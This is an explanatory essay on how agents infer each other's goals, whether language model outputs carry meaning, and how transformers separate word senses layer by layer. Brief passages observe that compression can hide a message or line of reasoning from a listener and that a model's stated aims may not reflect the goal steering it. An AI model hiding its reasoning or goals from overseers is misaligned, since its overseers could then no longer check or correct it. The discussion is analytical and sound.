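4. They have similar preferences, which lead each to infer the other's intent correctly.
5. They are "reasonably performant": they can learn from experience, and their preferences are about as rational as natural selection requires.

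Without mutual influence, there is no experience ζ to start from. Similar experiences give both agents the symbols they need, and the competence condition covers the learning that the paper assumes. Similar preferences matter most for the formula, because the observer uses its own preferences in place of the other agent's.

The formula doesn't include feelings. They are on the list because preferences arise from them and because Bennett includes them in rough equivalence. The thesis cuts the conditions to three: mutual influence, similar experiences and similar preferences. That seems an improvement, since by this rule two agents with the same preferences would infer each other's meaning correctly wherever those preferences came from.

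### Three ways to get it wrong

An observer can infer the wrong goal even when the right one is among its candidates. Suppose the old hare only wanted the young one to run when it heard a thump, and did not care how it responded to rustles. The young hare considered that goal but chose the warning instead. An observer whose preferences are unlike the other agent's will make worse mistakes, because it will discard the right goal at the second step.

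People start from their own preferences when inferring what others want, and they can correct the resulting errors. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult ate raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked a child for some. Most of the children preferred the crackers themselves. Only 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds'. The lower figure represents one child out of eight, so it is imprecise.

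*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains the change as a rational response to evidence. Its model compares two hypotheses, that everyone has the same preferences and that each person has their own. The second can fit any pattern of choices, so its probability is spread over more patterns, and it is less probable than the first when there are few observations. With more observations, small but reliable differences between people add up and make the second more probable. In simulations, more data moved the prediction from crackers to broccoli, as age did for the children.

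How much the older children understood is less clear. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* points out that a child could pass the test by noticing that this adult and broccoli go together, without understanding that the adult sees broccoli differently. According to *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism*, typically developing two-year-olds still let their own desires guide their predictions, and children recognize that desires are subjective at about four.

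Even adults tend to assume that other people share their tastes. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), 31 hungry people learned which snack a stranger had chosen from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, with feedback that was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants made more errors where the stranger's taste differed from their own. This difference in errors shrank with practice but remained in the last ten rounds, when participants had stopped improving.

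A second group of 30 had to learn the "correct" snacks without knowing that a person had chosen them, and showed the same bias. So the bias may be part of how people learn in general, more than how they understand each other. In simulations, learners with this bias did better on average than neutral ones. That makes sense for snacks, where about 70 per cent of people agreed on the average pair. The same bias would presumably be a handicap with an agent whose preferences were unrelated to ours.

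More observation can therefore correct a wrong guess about a goal, but Bennett's formula doesn't show how. It always ranks the candidates by the observer's own preferences and, as written, starts only from occasions on which the other agent affected the observer. If the old hare hears a rustle and doesn't thump, that is good evidence that its thumps are not warnings. But its silence doesn't change the young hare's decision, so the occasion isn't included in ζ. In the thesis, Bennett says observers start from their own preferences and adjust, citing Tarantola and colleagues among others. This is closer to what people do, but he gives no formula for the adjustment.

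**One agent taken for many, or for none.** To apply the rule, the observer has to work out which events the same agent caused. If one program set a city's traffic lights, delivery prices and job advertisements in pursuit of a single goal, residents might explain each change separately and attribute three goals to three agents, or blame the market and attribute no goal at all.

Whether we see a goal in a movement depends partly on what is moving. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* describes an experiment by Woodward with infants of five and nine months. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys changed places. They looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new position, as though they had expected the hand to keep its goal. They showed no such difference when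 a mechanical grasping device did the reaching.

According to Bennett, an observer can notice an agent only if it has an incentive to do so and is able to represent the agent. More observation can help when an agent goes unnoticed. The residents could compare notes and find that prices and traffic lights change together, but they would first need some reason to compare. People also make the opposite mistake and see intentions in the sun, trees and mountains.

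**A goal the observer cannot express.** Every candidate in the formula is a task in the observer's own vocabulary. Suppose the old hare thumps to keep others off the clover. None of the young hare's four facts is about clover, so the closest it can come to this goal is "run when I thump". That fits every occasion so far but does not help the young hare predict where the old hare will thump next, and hearing another thousand thumps would not change this.

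This failure would make a machine "utterly incomprehensible". Observation alone can't repair it, but a larger vocabulary could. A vocabulary also depends on an organism's surroundings, so a scientific instrument can add facts to it. People can't hear the high-pitched calls of bats, but a detector that lowers the pitch lets them tell one call from another. However, someone has to suspect that there is something to measure before building the instrument, and the instrument has to turn the measurement into a form that people can use.

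### Signals that look like noise

The 2021 argument about compression describes one way to mistake an agent for something that isn't one. Suppose a weather station sends one binary digit a day, 0 for dry and 1 for wet, and nine days in ten are dry. Anyone listening would notice the long runs of zeros. But the station could send a thousand days together, using short codes for common patterns and long codes for rare ones. In the best case it would need about 469 digits, if the weather on one day doesn't depend on the day before. Zeros and ones would then be about equally common, and no digit would help predict the next.

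Bennett (2021) argued that a listener who doesn't know a signal's code would hear only noise. A longer recording would only add more noise. The listener could still make progress by looking beyond the signal, for instance by noticing that people who receive it carry umbrellas on days when it rains.

In the thesis, Bennett extends the argument from signals to behaviour, claiming that an agent too unlike us would seem to act at random because we could not represent the pattern in what it does. This step is weaker than the argument about signals, because an agent that pursues a goal effectively keeps bringing about the same kind of result, whatever route it takes. A beginner may find a chess program's moves baffling and still see that it always wins. Compression can hide a message or a line of reasoning, but it hides a goal only if the observer also cannot detect the results.

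The thesis also reverses the comparison in the 2023 paper's title. Bennett writes that from a language model's position, people resemble the unknowable cosmic horrors of H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, because they control the machinery the model runs on and could turn it off. This control gives the people who run a model an advantage over anyone listening for extraterrestrials, because they can record and change what happens inside the model as well as study its signals.

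### Bennett's verdict on chatbots

Writing in 2023 about the chatbots of the time, such as ChatGPT and Bing Chat, Bennett concludes that language models "do not mean anything at all". He compares talking to a chatbot with the mirror test for self-awareness, in which a cat may attack its reflection because it does not recognise itself. A chatbot reflects our own written language back at us, and we ascribe feelings and motives to it because we evolved to do so with one another. People did the same with ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Bennett adds that the meaning we find in a language model's output can still be useful.

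Bennett's main reason for concluding that a language model means nothing is that no feelings drive it, so it cannot have symbols roughly equivalent to ours. If anything drives it, he says, it is our prompts. But if a model's symbols are not equivalent to ours, it follows only that the model does not mean what we take it to mean. It might still mean something else, as a creature with strange feelings would. To show that it means nothing, Bennett would also have to show that it has nothing that could serve as a feeling.

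Bennett also suspects that language models are poor learners, because their training does not select for weak rules. If a hall of mirrors shows one object from four angles, a good learner has a single symbol for the object and treats the four views as signs of it. A poor learner has a separate symbol for each view, so a fifth mirror does not help it. Poor learning would also explain why language models need so much data.

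He offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that models could imitate arithmetic convincingly without understanding it, for which he cites a 2020 article on GPT-3. The second is a query he put to Bing Chat in February 2023 about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites. Bing Chat answered that several people of that name lived in the area, each with a different job or hobby. The example illustrates his idea well, but a single query can't show how a model represents people in general, and a search tool that fails to merge records might make the same mistake. The 2025 thesis repeats the point about arithmetic and adds that models handle short numbers but fail with long ones. Models have improved greatly at mathematics since GPT-3, so the point can't be assumed to apply to current ones.

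The criticism concerns the fifth condition, competence, and so how well a model could understand us. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that a model's words mean nothing, because when a learner has four symbols for one object, all four are still symbols.

To solve these two problems, Bennett proposes that engineers simulate human feelings, so that a model has motives like ours, and train it to find weak rules, so that it learns efficiently. He expects a system built this way to mean what it says and to understand what we mean.

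### Are similar feelings necessary?

Bennett allows that a reward function can stand in for feelings. If it can, the most obvious candidate in a language model is the reward used in training on human feedback. This reward is a predicted human rating, and it makes the model more likely to give some answers than others, much as people in Bennett's account acquire preferences from their feelings.

Bennett defines preferences as only a ranking of symbols, so training by reward seems to give a model something that fits his definition. He says that models "mimic" human preferences, but his definition doesn't distinguish mimicking a ranking from having one.

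It is harder to say whether training also gives a model feelings. Bennett defines an organism's feelings as statements in its own vocabulary, which makes them states of its own body. The predicted ratings come from a separate network, and a model normally answers its users without that network's scores. Its preferences would then result from past rewards, with no present feeling behind them, unless some pattern in its own activations has taken over that role. We could only find out by examining the activations.

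The rewards also differ in kind from ours. They record which answers people approved of, whereas human feelings include hunger, pain and fear. A model could agree with people about which sentences are good but have quite different preferences about everything else. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot means what we would mean by "I want to help", but it doesn't show that the chatbot means nothing.

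Animals are an obvious test of whether understanding requires similar feelings. People who train tracking dogs know how badly a dog wants to follow a scent, though they have never felt that desire themselves. Bennett could reply that dogs and people are alike in a deeper way, since he notes that other species must also eat, sleep and procreate. That reply has some force for dogs, but it doesn't work for the chess program, which needs none of these things. We can still tell that the program is trying to win. To do this, we need to be able to represent winning and imagine preferring it, which a spectator who finds chess tedious can also do.

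Bennett could answer that we have only predicted the chess program, which is different from comprehending what someone means. A person born unable to feel pain can learn that others pull their hands away from a hot stove, and can fetch a doctor when a friend says "I'm in pain". The two friends' symbols for pain are not roughly equivalent under the 2023 definition, because their feelings differ, but they may well be under the thesis's version, which is based on behaviour. The person who can't feel pain seems to understand the word partly, without some of what others associate with it. If understanding comes in degrees like this, similar feelings make it easier and fuller, but some understanding is possible without them.

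Nobody appears to have published a reply to the 2023 paper's account of meaning. The closest is a 2025 objection by Chris Fields and colleagues to Bennett's wider theory. They wrote that the theory describes how attention is controlled but does not place the experience of that control at any boundary, inside or outside the system. Bennett answers that the boundary lies in an organism's predictions of how others see it, because the organism can reason about and report only what those predictions contain. That exchange is about consciousness and does not address the intent rule. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* also argues that language models cannot have the right kind of intentions, while *Machines of Meaning* takes the opposite side.

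## Whether a language model's words mean anything

Bennett says that because no feelings drive chatbots, they don't mean anything by their words. Most of the philosophers and linguists who have argued about the question base their answers on other things, such as what a model learns from, whether it has intentions, or where its words came from. When a chemistry teacher says "Water boils at 100 degrees", the sentence is about water, and it is true if she means Celsius and ordinary air pressure. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the same sentence is about water, or about anything, when a language model writes it.

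### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that it is not. They call any observable piece of language, such as ink on a page, a form. They define meaning as the relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. Somebody who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind. Their argument runs:

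1. Meaning connects linguistic form with something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the connection.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that, and A takes it for a real answer. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on how to defend himself or herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help,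 because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus could easily predict the sentence about boiling if B had often written it. But even though it lives in water, it wouldn't know that the sentence was about water.

In the story, the octopus can't pick out a coconut, and it eventually writes something useless. The second prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. A network that has learned general patterns doesn't need to memorise replies. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many, because people always have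 new things to say, and that no amount of text would therefore be enough.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain how text could carry so much information. People's thoughts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can infer the thoughts from the writing, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a mathematical result that measuring one quantity over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct how a system moves in several dimensions. Form therefore seems to contain more information than Bender and Koller allowed. But none of this helps their octopus choose the coconut from a row of objects, and they could insist that this ability is what counts.

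A model's success with text could hardly refute them anyway. They admit that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if programs that learn to translate without matched pairs of sentences became as accurate as ordinary translation programs. But they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could draw the same inference about any other task a model learned from text alone.

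### No intentions, no meaning

A model might learn a great deal about water and still mean nothing, if meaning something takes an intention. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*:

1. What an expression means on a given occasion depends on the intentions of whoever produces it.
2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. So their outputs mean nothing.

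Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would say her statement is false, although everyone around her can think of a reading on which it is true. Her intention in using the word "bat" determines what she said. This intention can be simpler than those in Grice's definition. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and her intention consists in the fact that the animal concept led her to speak.

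"Water boils at 100 degrees" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit. If nothing in the model determines which scale "degrees" stands for, there is no fact about whether the model's sentence is true.

Hattangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a model has no such intentions. The program that cuts text into tokens splits it into common strings of characters, not units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so nothing about its numbers shows that they represent language. Throughout training, the network learns to predict tokens, and chance partly determines which token it produces.

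Some of these reasons rest on mistakes about how the models work. "Bat" has the same vector in every sentence only when it enters the network, and attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words. Models are also trained on human feedback, which favours highly rated answers rather than the prediction of existing text. Similar networks can learn about proteins, but that is little evidence of what a network has learned from language.

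A model would come close to having an intention, by Hattangadi and Schoubye's own standard, if one pattern of activations stood for the animal, another stood for the cricket bat, and the animal pattern caused the model to write "bat". Researchers can look for such patterns. Hattangadi and Schoubye would presumably answer that the patterns represent only which tokens go together, not bats. That answer is about grounding rather than intentions, so their case against the model also needs an argument about grounding.

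Hattangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people can learn so much from chatbots if the chatbots' sentences mean nothing. Readers interpret the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and choose the reading that makes it relevant and informative. Hattangadi and Schoubye also discuss a comparison with photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps her meaning because the machine leaves her text unchanged, whereas a language model composes new text. This distinction works for new sentences, but less well for "Water boils at 100 degrees", which many people have written and a model may reproduce.

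Some philosophers dispute that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Internalists hold that a word can get its meaning from its role among the user's other concepts, while externalists hold that the meaning can come from facts outside the user's head, such as the word's history.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill take a broadly internalist view:

1. A word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role.
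2. People's conceptual roles shaped the text they wrote, so text contains evidence of those roles.
3. Models succeed at tasks that depend on relations between concepts, which suggests that they have recovered some of these roles.
4. So models have captured part of what our words mean.

They support conceptual role with the example of postage stamps, which could be made of clear glass or, for very large parcels, be larger than a house. Nobody has considered all these objects in advance, so "postage stamp" can't get its meaning from a list of them. Its meaning comes roughly from the way stamps are used, which is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Other expressions, such as "aphid-sized accordion", make sense although no such thing exists.

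People also talked meaningfully about water long before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched a concept they already had. On this view, a model's sentence about boiling has part of the meaning ours has if the model connects boiling with heat and steam, gives a lower boiling point at high altitude and converts 100 degrees Celsius to 212 Fahrenheit. Piantadosi and Hill think a model's sentences also have a simple kind of intention behind them, because the sentences come from internal states that are related in these ways.

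However, one pattern of relations can fit many different things. Hattangadi and Schoubye make this point about "and". A model may follow the logician's rules for the word perfectly. But an electronic gate that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, and its states might stand for anything with two values, or for nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think structure may be all that words like "and" need, but they raise the same difficulty for words about the world. Indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why ours fits this world.

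*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people there would have made the same inferences with the word "water" as people here, but their word referred to XYZ and ours to H₂O.

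Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as one part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others. But a sentence can hardly be true of water if it isn't about any particular liquid. So conceptual role may explain how a model reasons well with the word "water", but not how the model's claims about water could be true.

### Reference inherited from people

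Mandelkern and Linzen draw an externalist lesson from Twin Earth. If nothing in people's heads made "water" refer to H₂O or to XYZ, then the history of the word must have done so, and the words in a model's training text have a history too. They reason as follows:

1. What a word refers to depends on the history of its use in a linguistic community, and not on what the user knows or has experienced.
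2. The words from which a model learns have such a history.
3. A member of the community can use these words with the reference they already have.
4. So a model's words refer, if the model belongs to our linguistic community.

Suppose some ants, walking through sand, happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke has just read the same sentence, knows nothing else about Peano, and texts it to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, but his words are about Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on that sentence seems to have picked up the name in much the same way. Likewise, its word "water" would refer to H₂O, because the people who wrote its training text lived on Earth.

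One might doubt that a program can belong to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they think a model's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it belongs. They compare the model with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. But Izzy is human, and readers probably credit him with intentions that they would hesitate to credit to a program.

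Those intentions may be necessary for reference. Saul Kripke, a founder of this account of reference, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model cannot inherit reference, because it has no intention of following anyone's usage. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a weak, implicit intention of this kind may be necessary, and leave open whether models have it. They warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without a clear idea of a linguistic community.

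Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) explains what a model's words mean without appealing to intentions. As Hattangadi and Schoubye describe the view, a name in a model's output refers to the dominant causal source of the information that the model associates with it. They object that this picks out the wrong person when people share a name. If most of the text about "Muhammad" concerned a famous boxer, a chatbot that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This objection again assumes that a name has only one vector. Activations depend on context, so a model could keep information about the boxer separate from information about the customer.

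Inherited reference requires very little of the person or model using a word. Luke refers to Peano even though his only belief about Peano is false, and a model could similarly refer to water without having learned anything true about it.

### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2026, start from a model's internal states. They ask when a state is about something in the world, whatever anyone takes the model's words to mean:

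1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.
2. People who live in the world wrote the training text, so states learned from text can carry information about the world.
3. Training that rewards true answers selects states for carrying such information.
4. So some of a model's internal states are about the world, and the outputs they help to produce are too.

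They set aside the other kinds of grounding because those only connect representations with each other. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

The requirement of selection explains how error is possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be mistaken. Brain cells that respond to edges in a scene can be, because evolution selected them to detect edges, so firing without an edge is an error. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

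Next-token prediction also has a standard of success, but it concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction may still be enough in some cases for a model's internal states to be about something else, as when a model learns to keep track of a game board by predicting legal moves. Their main argument concerns human feedback. When raters reward truthful answers, training favours states that help the model get the facts right. If one of these states tracks the boiling point of water, it is about water, and so is the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees". If the same model wrote "50 degrees", it would have failed at something its training selected it to do.

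But raters can only reward answers based on what they believe. Most of them know when water boils, but if they shared a false belief, a state that tracked their opinion would earn more reward than one that tracked the facts. Ratings may therefore select states that are about what people think, and wherever people are right, these would be hard to tell apart from states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly note that a model can have the function of stating facts even if it often fails, but this doesn't settle whether ratings select for that function or for matching raters' opinions.

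Wojciech Kryszak raised another difficulty in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper. Engineers also tune simple automatic controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a set temperature, until the controllers' internal states guide them successfully. If the two conditions are enough, those states might be about temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they never claim that representing something requires a mind or understanding. But then *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a fair question for them: why does referential grounding matter if it isn't evidence of understanding?

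### What images, tools and rewards change

These are the verdicts on "Water boils at 100 degrees", first for a model trained only to predict text and then for one with other kinds of training:

| What meaning requires | Trained only to predict text | Also trained with images, tools or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A link between form and what speakers intend (Bender and Koller) | Means nothing | Could mean something, as far as the new data reflect speakers' intentions |
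| An intention in whoever produces the words (Hattangadi and Schoubye) | Means nothing | Still means nothing, unless the model acquires intentions |
| A role among other concepts (Piantadosi and Hill) | Means part of what we mean | Means more of it, by degrees |
| A history of use in a linguistic community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Is about water, if the model belongs to the community | No change |
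| States selected for carrying information (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Uncertain | Is about water, if training rewarded getting the facts right |

Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. Today's chatbots have usually also been trained on human feedback, and often on images, so the octopus no longer represents them well. Bender and Koller would probably value interaction more than images, though. They cite findings that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and that toddlers have larger vocabularies if adults often name what the child is already looking at.

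Coelho Mollo and Millière think that adding pictures to a model's training does little by itself to give its words meaning. They imagine an implant that records everything its wearer senses and does, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would connect words with sights and movements as richly as possible, but it would still have learned only to continue recordings.

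Coelho Mollo and Millière think the important question is whether success in training depends on the world. They point to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements and so favours states that help the robot achieve a physical result. Suppose developers trained a model to boil water with a real heater and thermometer, and rewarded it only when the water boiled. A state that tracked people's opinions about boiling would earn no reward where those opinions were wrong. This would remove the difficulty about raters, at least for boiling water.

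Giving a model a thermometer after training would provide new information without changing what training selected its states for. But Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a task described in the prompt might also give a model a standard of success outside language. They also leave open whether the trained network, one component of the system, or the whole loop does the representing when a model works with tools and a memory.

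Mandelkern and Linzen's case that a model's word "water" refers to water rests on the word's history of use, so giving the model a camera would add nothing to it. A camera could matter for new names, though. If a model saw an unknown beetle through a camera and made up a name for it, nothing in the training text would connect that name with the beetle.

Hattangadi and Schoubye treat later training, including training with human feedback, as more token prediction. They note that images also become tokens before a network processes them. They would have reason to change their verdict if researchers found that concepts inside a model guided its choice of words.

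### What no experiment could settle

Experiments can show whether a network has separate patterns for the two kinds of bat, or whether a state follows the facts when raters are wrong, but not which of these findings matter for meaning. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the parameters of a trained model. The two networks would write the same sentences and pass the same tests, so no measurement of them could settle whether their words mean the same. Piantadosi and Hill would have to say that they do, because they think meaning depends on how internal states relate to each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the accidental network represents nothing, because nothing selected its states. Mandelkern and Linzen would have to say that its first words, like the ants' trail, refer to nothing.

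Hattangadi and Schoubye similarly imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters and write the same things. They conclude that a model responds only to patterns that happen to go with meaning, not to meaning itself. An externalist would expect the same result but wouldn't draw that conclusion, because people on Earth and Twin Earth also use "water" in the same way while referring to different liquids.

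Recent work has brought some of the positions closer together but has not ended the disagreement. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if a model's words refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in how words relate to each other, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations. This would explain how a model gets the information that Coelho Mollo and Millière consider necessary, but it would not answer someone who thinks that meaning requires an intention.

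### Goals without meaning

A system can have a goal even if its words mean nothing. Suppose the model that learned to boil water keeps the heater on, turns it up when someone opens a window, and switches to a second heater when the first fails. It also prints "Water boils at 100 degrees". We would have good reason to say it was trying to boil the water, even if Hattangadi and Schoubye were right that the sentence meant nothing. They allow that if a model has any implicit intentions, these are intentions to predict tokens, which would be a kind of goal. If a model's words are meaningless, its "I want to help" is neither honest nor a lie, and we still have to find out what the model will do.

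Words can also have meaning without revealing a goal. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a model's word "help" could refer to help simply because people have used it that way, whatever the model was doing. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's internal states may have partly or fully "alien" contents, because training can favour states that track whatever is useful for prediction or reward, even if people don't divide up the world that way. The word "help" could then have its ordinary reference while the state that steered the model's behaviour tracked something else that we might have no word for.

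## How a model builds meaning layer by layer

Some arguments about whether a model's words mean anything, including Hattangadi and Schoubye's about the two kinds of bat, depend on claims about how the model works internally. Researchers can check such claims by recording and changing a network's activations. "Bank" is a useful example because it can mean the edge of a river or a company that lends money, and a model has to treat the two differently to predict the next word well.

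### How attention brings in the context

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "central bank", as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out. The layers can then give the word a different vector in each phrase.

Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) follows a single token through these additions.

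For attention, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices from training, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query q at the current position determines how much weight each position j receives:

weight_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here k_j is the key at position j, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The attention step then adds Σ_j weight_j v_j, the weighted sum of the values, to the current vector. The sums cover only the current position and earlier ones, so in "the bank of the river", the activations at "bank" can't reflect the word "river".

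Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers, the first associated with water and the second with money. In "the river bank", "bank" starts at (1, 2), closer to money than water, and its query is (2, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.85 | (3, −1) |
| bank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | (1, 1) |

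The weighted values add up to (2.65, −0.75), so the vector for "bank" becomes (3.65, 1.25) and now leans towards water. If "central" replaced "river", with the same key but a value of (−1, 3), the result would be (0.25, 4.65).

Real networks have many attention heads in each layer, each with its own matrices. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that connect an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In a model with 14 million parameters, one head gave the adjective an average weight of 0.76. But in phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", the same head gave most of its weight to "of", so it had mainly been attending to the word just before the noun. A neighbouring head still gave weight to the adjective in these phrases.

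Rivière and Trott then disabled both heads and measured how well the model's activations predicted people's ratings of how closely two uses of a word are related. The score fell further than when they disabled other heads in the same layer, by about 21 per cent of its original value. In a model with 410 million parameters, the heads they selected worked across more kinds of sentence, but disabling them made a difference of less than 1 per cent. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and several probably do overlapping work, so its distinction between meat and animal doesn't depend on any one of them.

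### Feed-forward steps and the final scores

The feed-forward step passes the vector at one position through a large set of artificial neurons. In a simple version, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and subtracts a threshold. If the result is positive, the neuron multiplies a fixed vector by that result and adds it to the original vector. Suppose one neuron has weights 1 and −1, a threshold of 1, and a fixed vector of (0.5, 0). For "the river bank", the vector is (3.65, 1.25), so the neuron computes 3.65 − 1.25 − 1 = 1.4. It then adds 1.4 × (0.5, 0) = (0.7, 0), and the vector becomes (4.35, 1.25). For "the central bank", the result is negative, so the neuron adds nothing.

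In a network with more dimensions, the same mechanism can add associated facts that aren't in the text. A neuron that responds to the river sense could add information about mud or erosion. Training stores these associations in the neuron's weights.

After the last layer, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "eroded", with output vector (1, 0), and "lent", with (0, 1). After "the river bank", their scores are 4.35 and 1.25, which makes "eroded" 96 per cent probable, compared with 92 per cent without the feed-forward step. After "the central bank", "lent" is about 99 per cent probable.

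Researchers can also apply this final scoring to the activations at an earlier layer. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) does this for "The steep bank was" and "The closed bank was" in the model Phi-2, and subtracts one set of scores from the other. At the word "bank", the first phrase gives higher scores to "slopes", "erosion" and "steep", and the second to "doors", "branch" and "closed". Each list includes the adjective from its own phrase, so part of the difference may be just the previous word carried forward. "Erosion" and "branch" must come from associations that the model learned in training.

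Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the distance between the vectors for the two senses of ambiguous words at each layer of three models. A distance of 0 means that two vectors point the same way, and 1 means that they are at right angles. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle ones and 0.42 in the late ones. The predictions kept diverging until the end, even as the vectors moved closer together in the late layers. Two vectors at a small angle can lead to very different next tokens, so the angle is a poor measure of whether a model treats two uses of a word alike.

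Scott and colleagues also copied activations from one sentence into another and measured how many of the ten most probable tokens then matched those of the source sentence. Copying late-layer activations gave a match of about 95 per cent, which is unsurprising because little computation remains between those activations and the prediction. For words with unrelated senses, the match was 23 to 34 per cent in the early layers and roughly 66 to 79 per cent in the middle layers, so most of what shapes the prediction is in place by the middle of the network.

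Some of the sentences in this study are badly chosen, though. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The words that best show which meaning is intended come after "bank", so any difference in the activations at "bank" comes from the words before it. Rivière and Trott avoided this problem by using only nouns whose meaning is settled by an earlier word.

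*ICA Lens* (2026) also points to the middle layers. It uses a statistical method to split activations into components, then shortens the preceding text to find how much of it each component needs. In three small models, components that needed only the current token dominated the early layers. Those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers, though every layer contained a mixture.

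### Features and superposition

In the imaginary network, one number stood for water and the other for money, but individual numbers in a real network rarely correspond to properties so neatly. Most researchers instead assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If **u** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product of the activations with **u** measures how strongly the feature is present.

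Beckmann and Queloz describe an example that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active in response to photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, though the test used a strength that ordinary text never produces.

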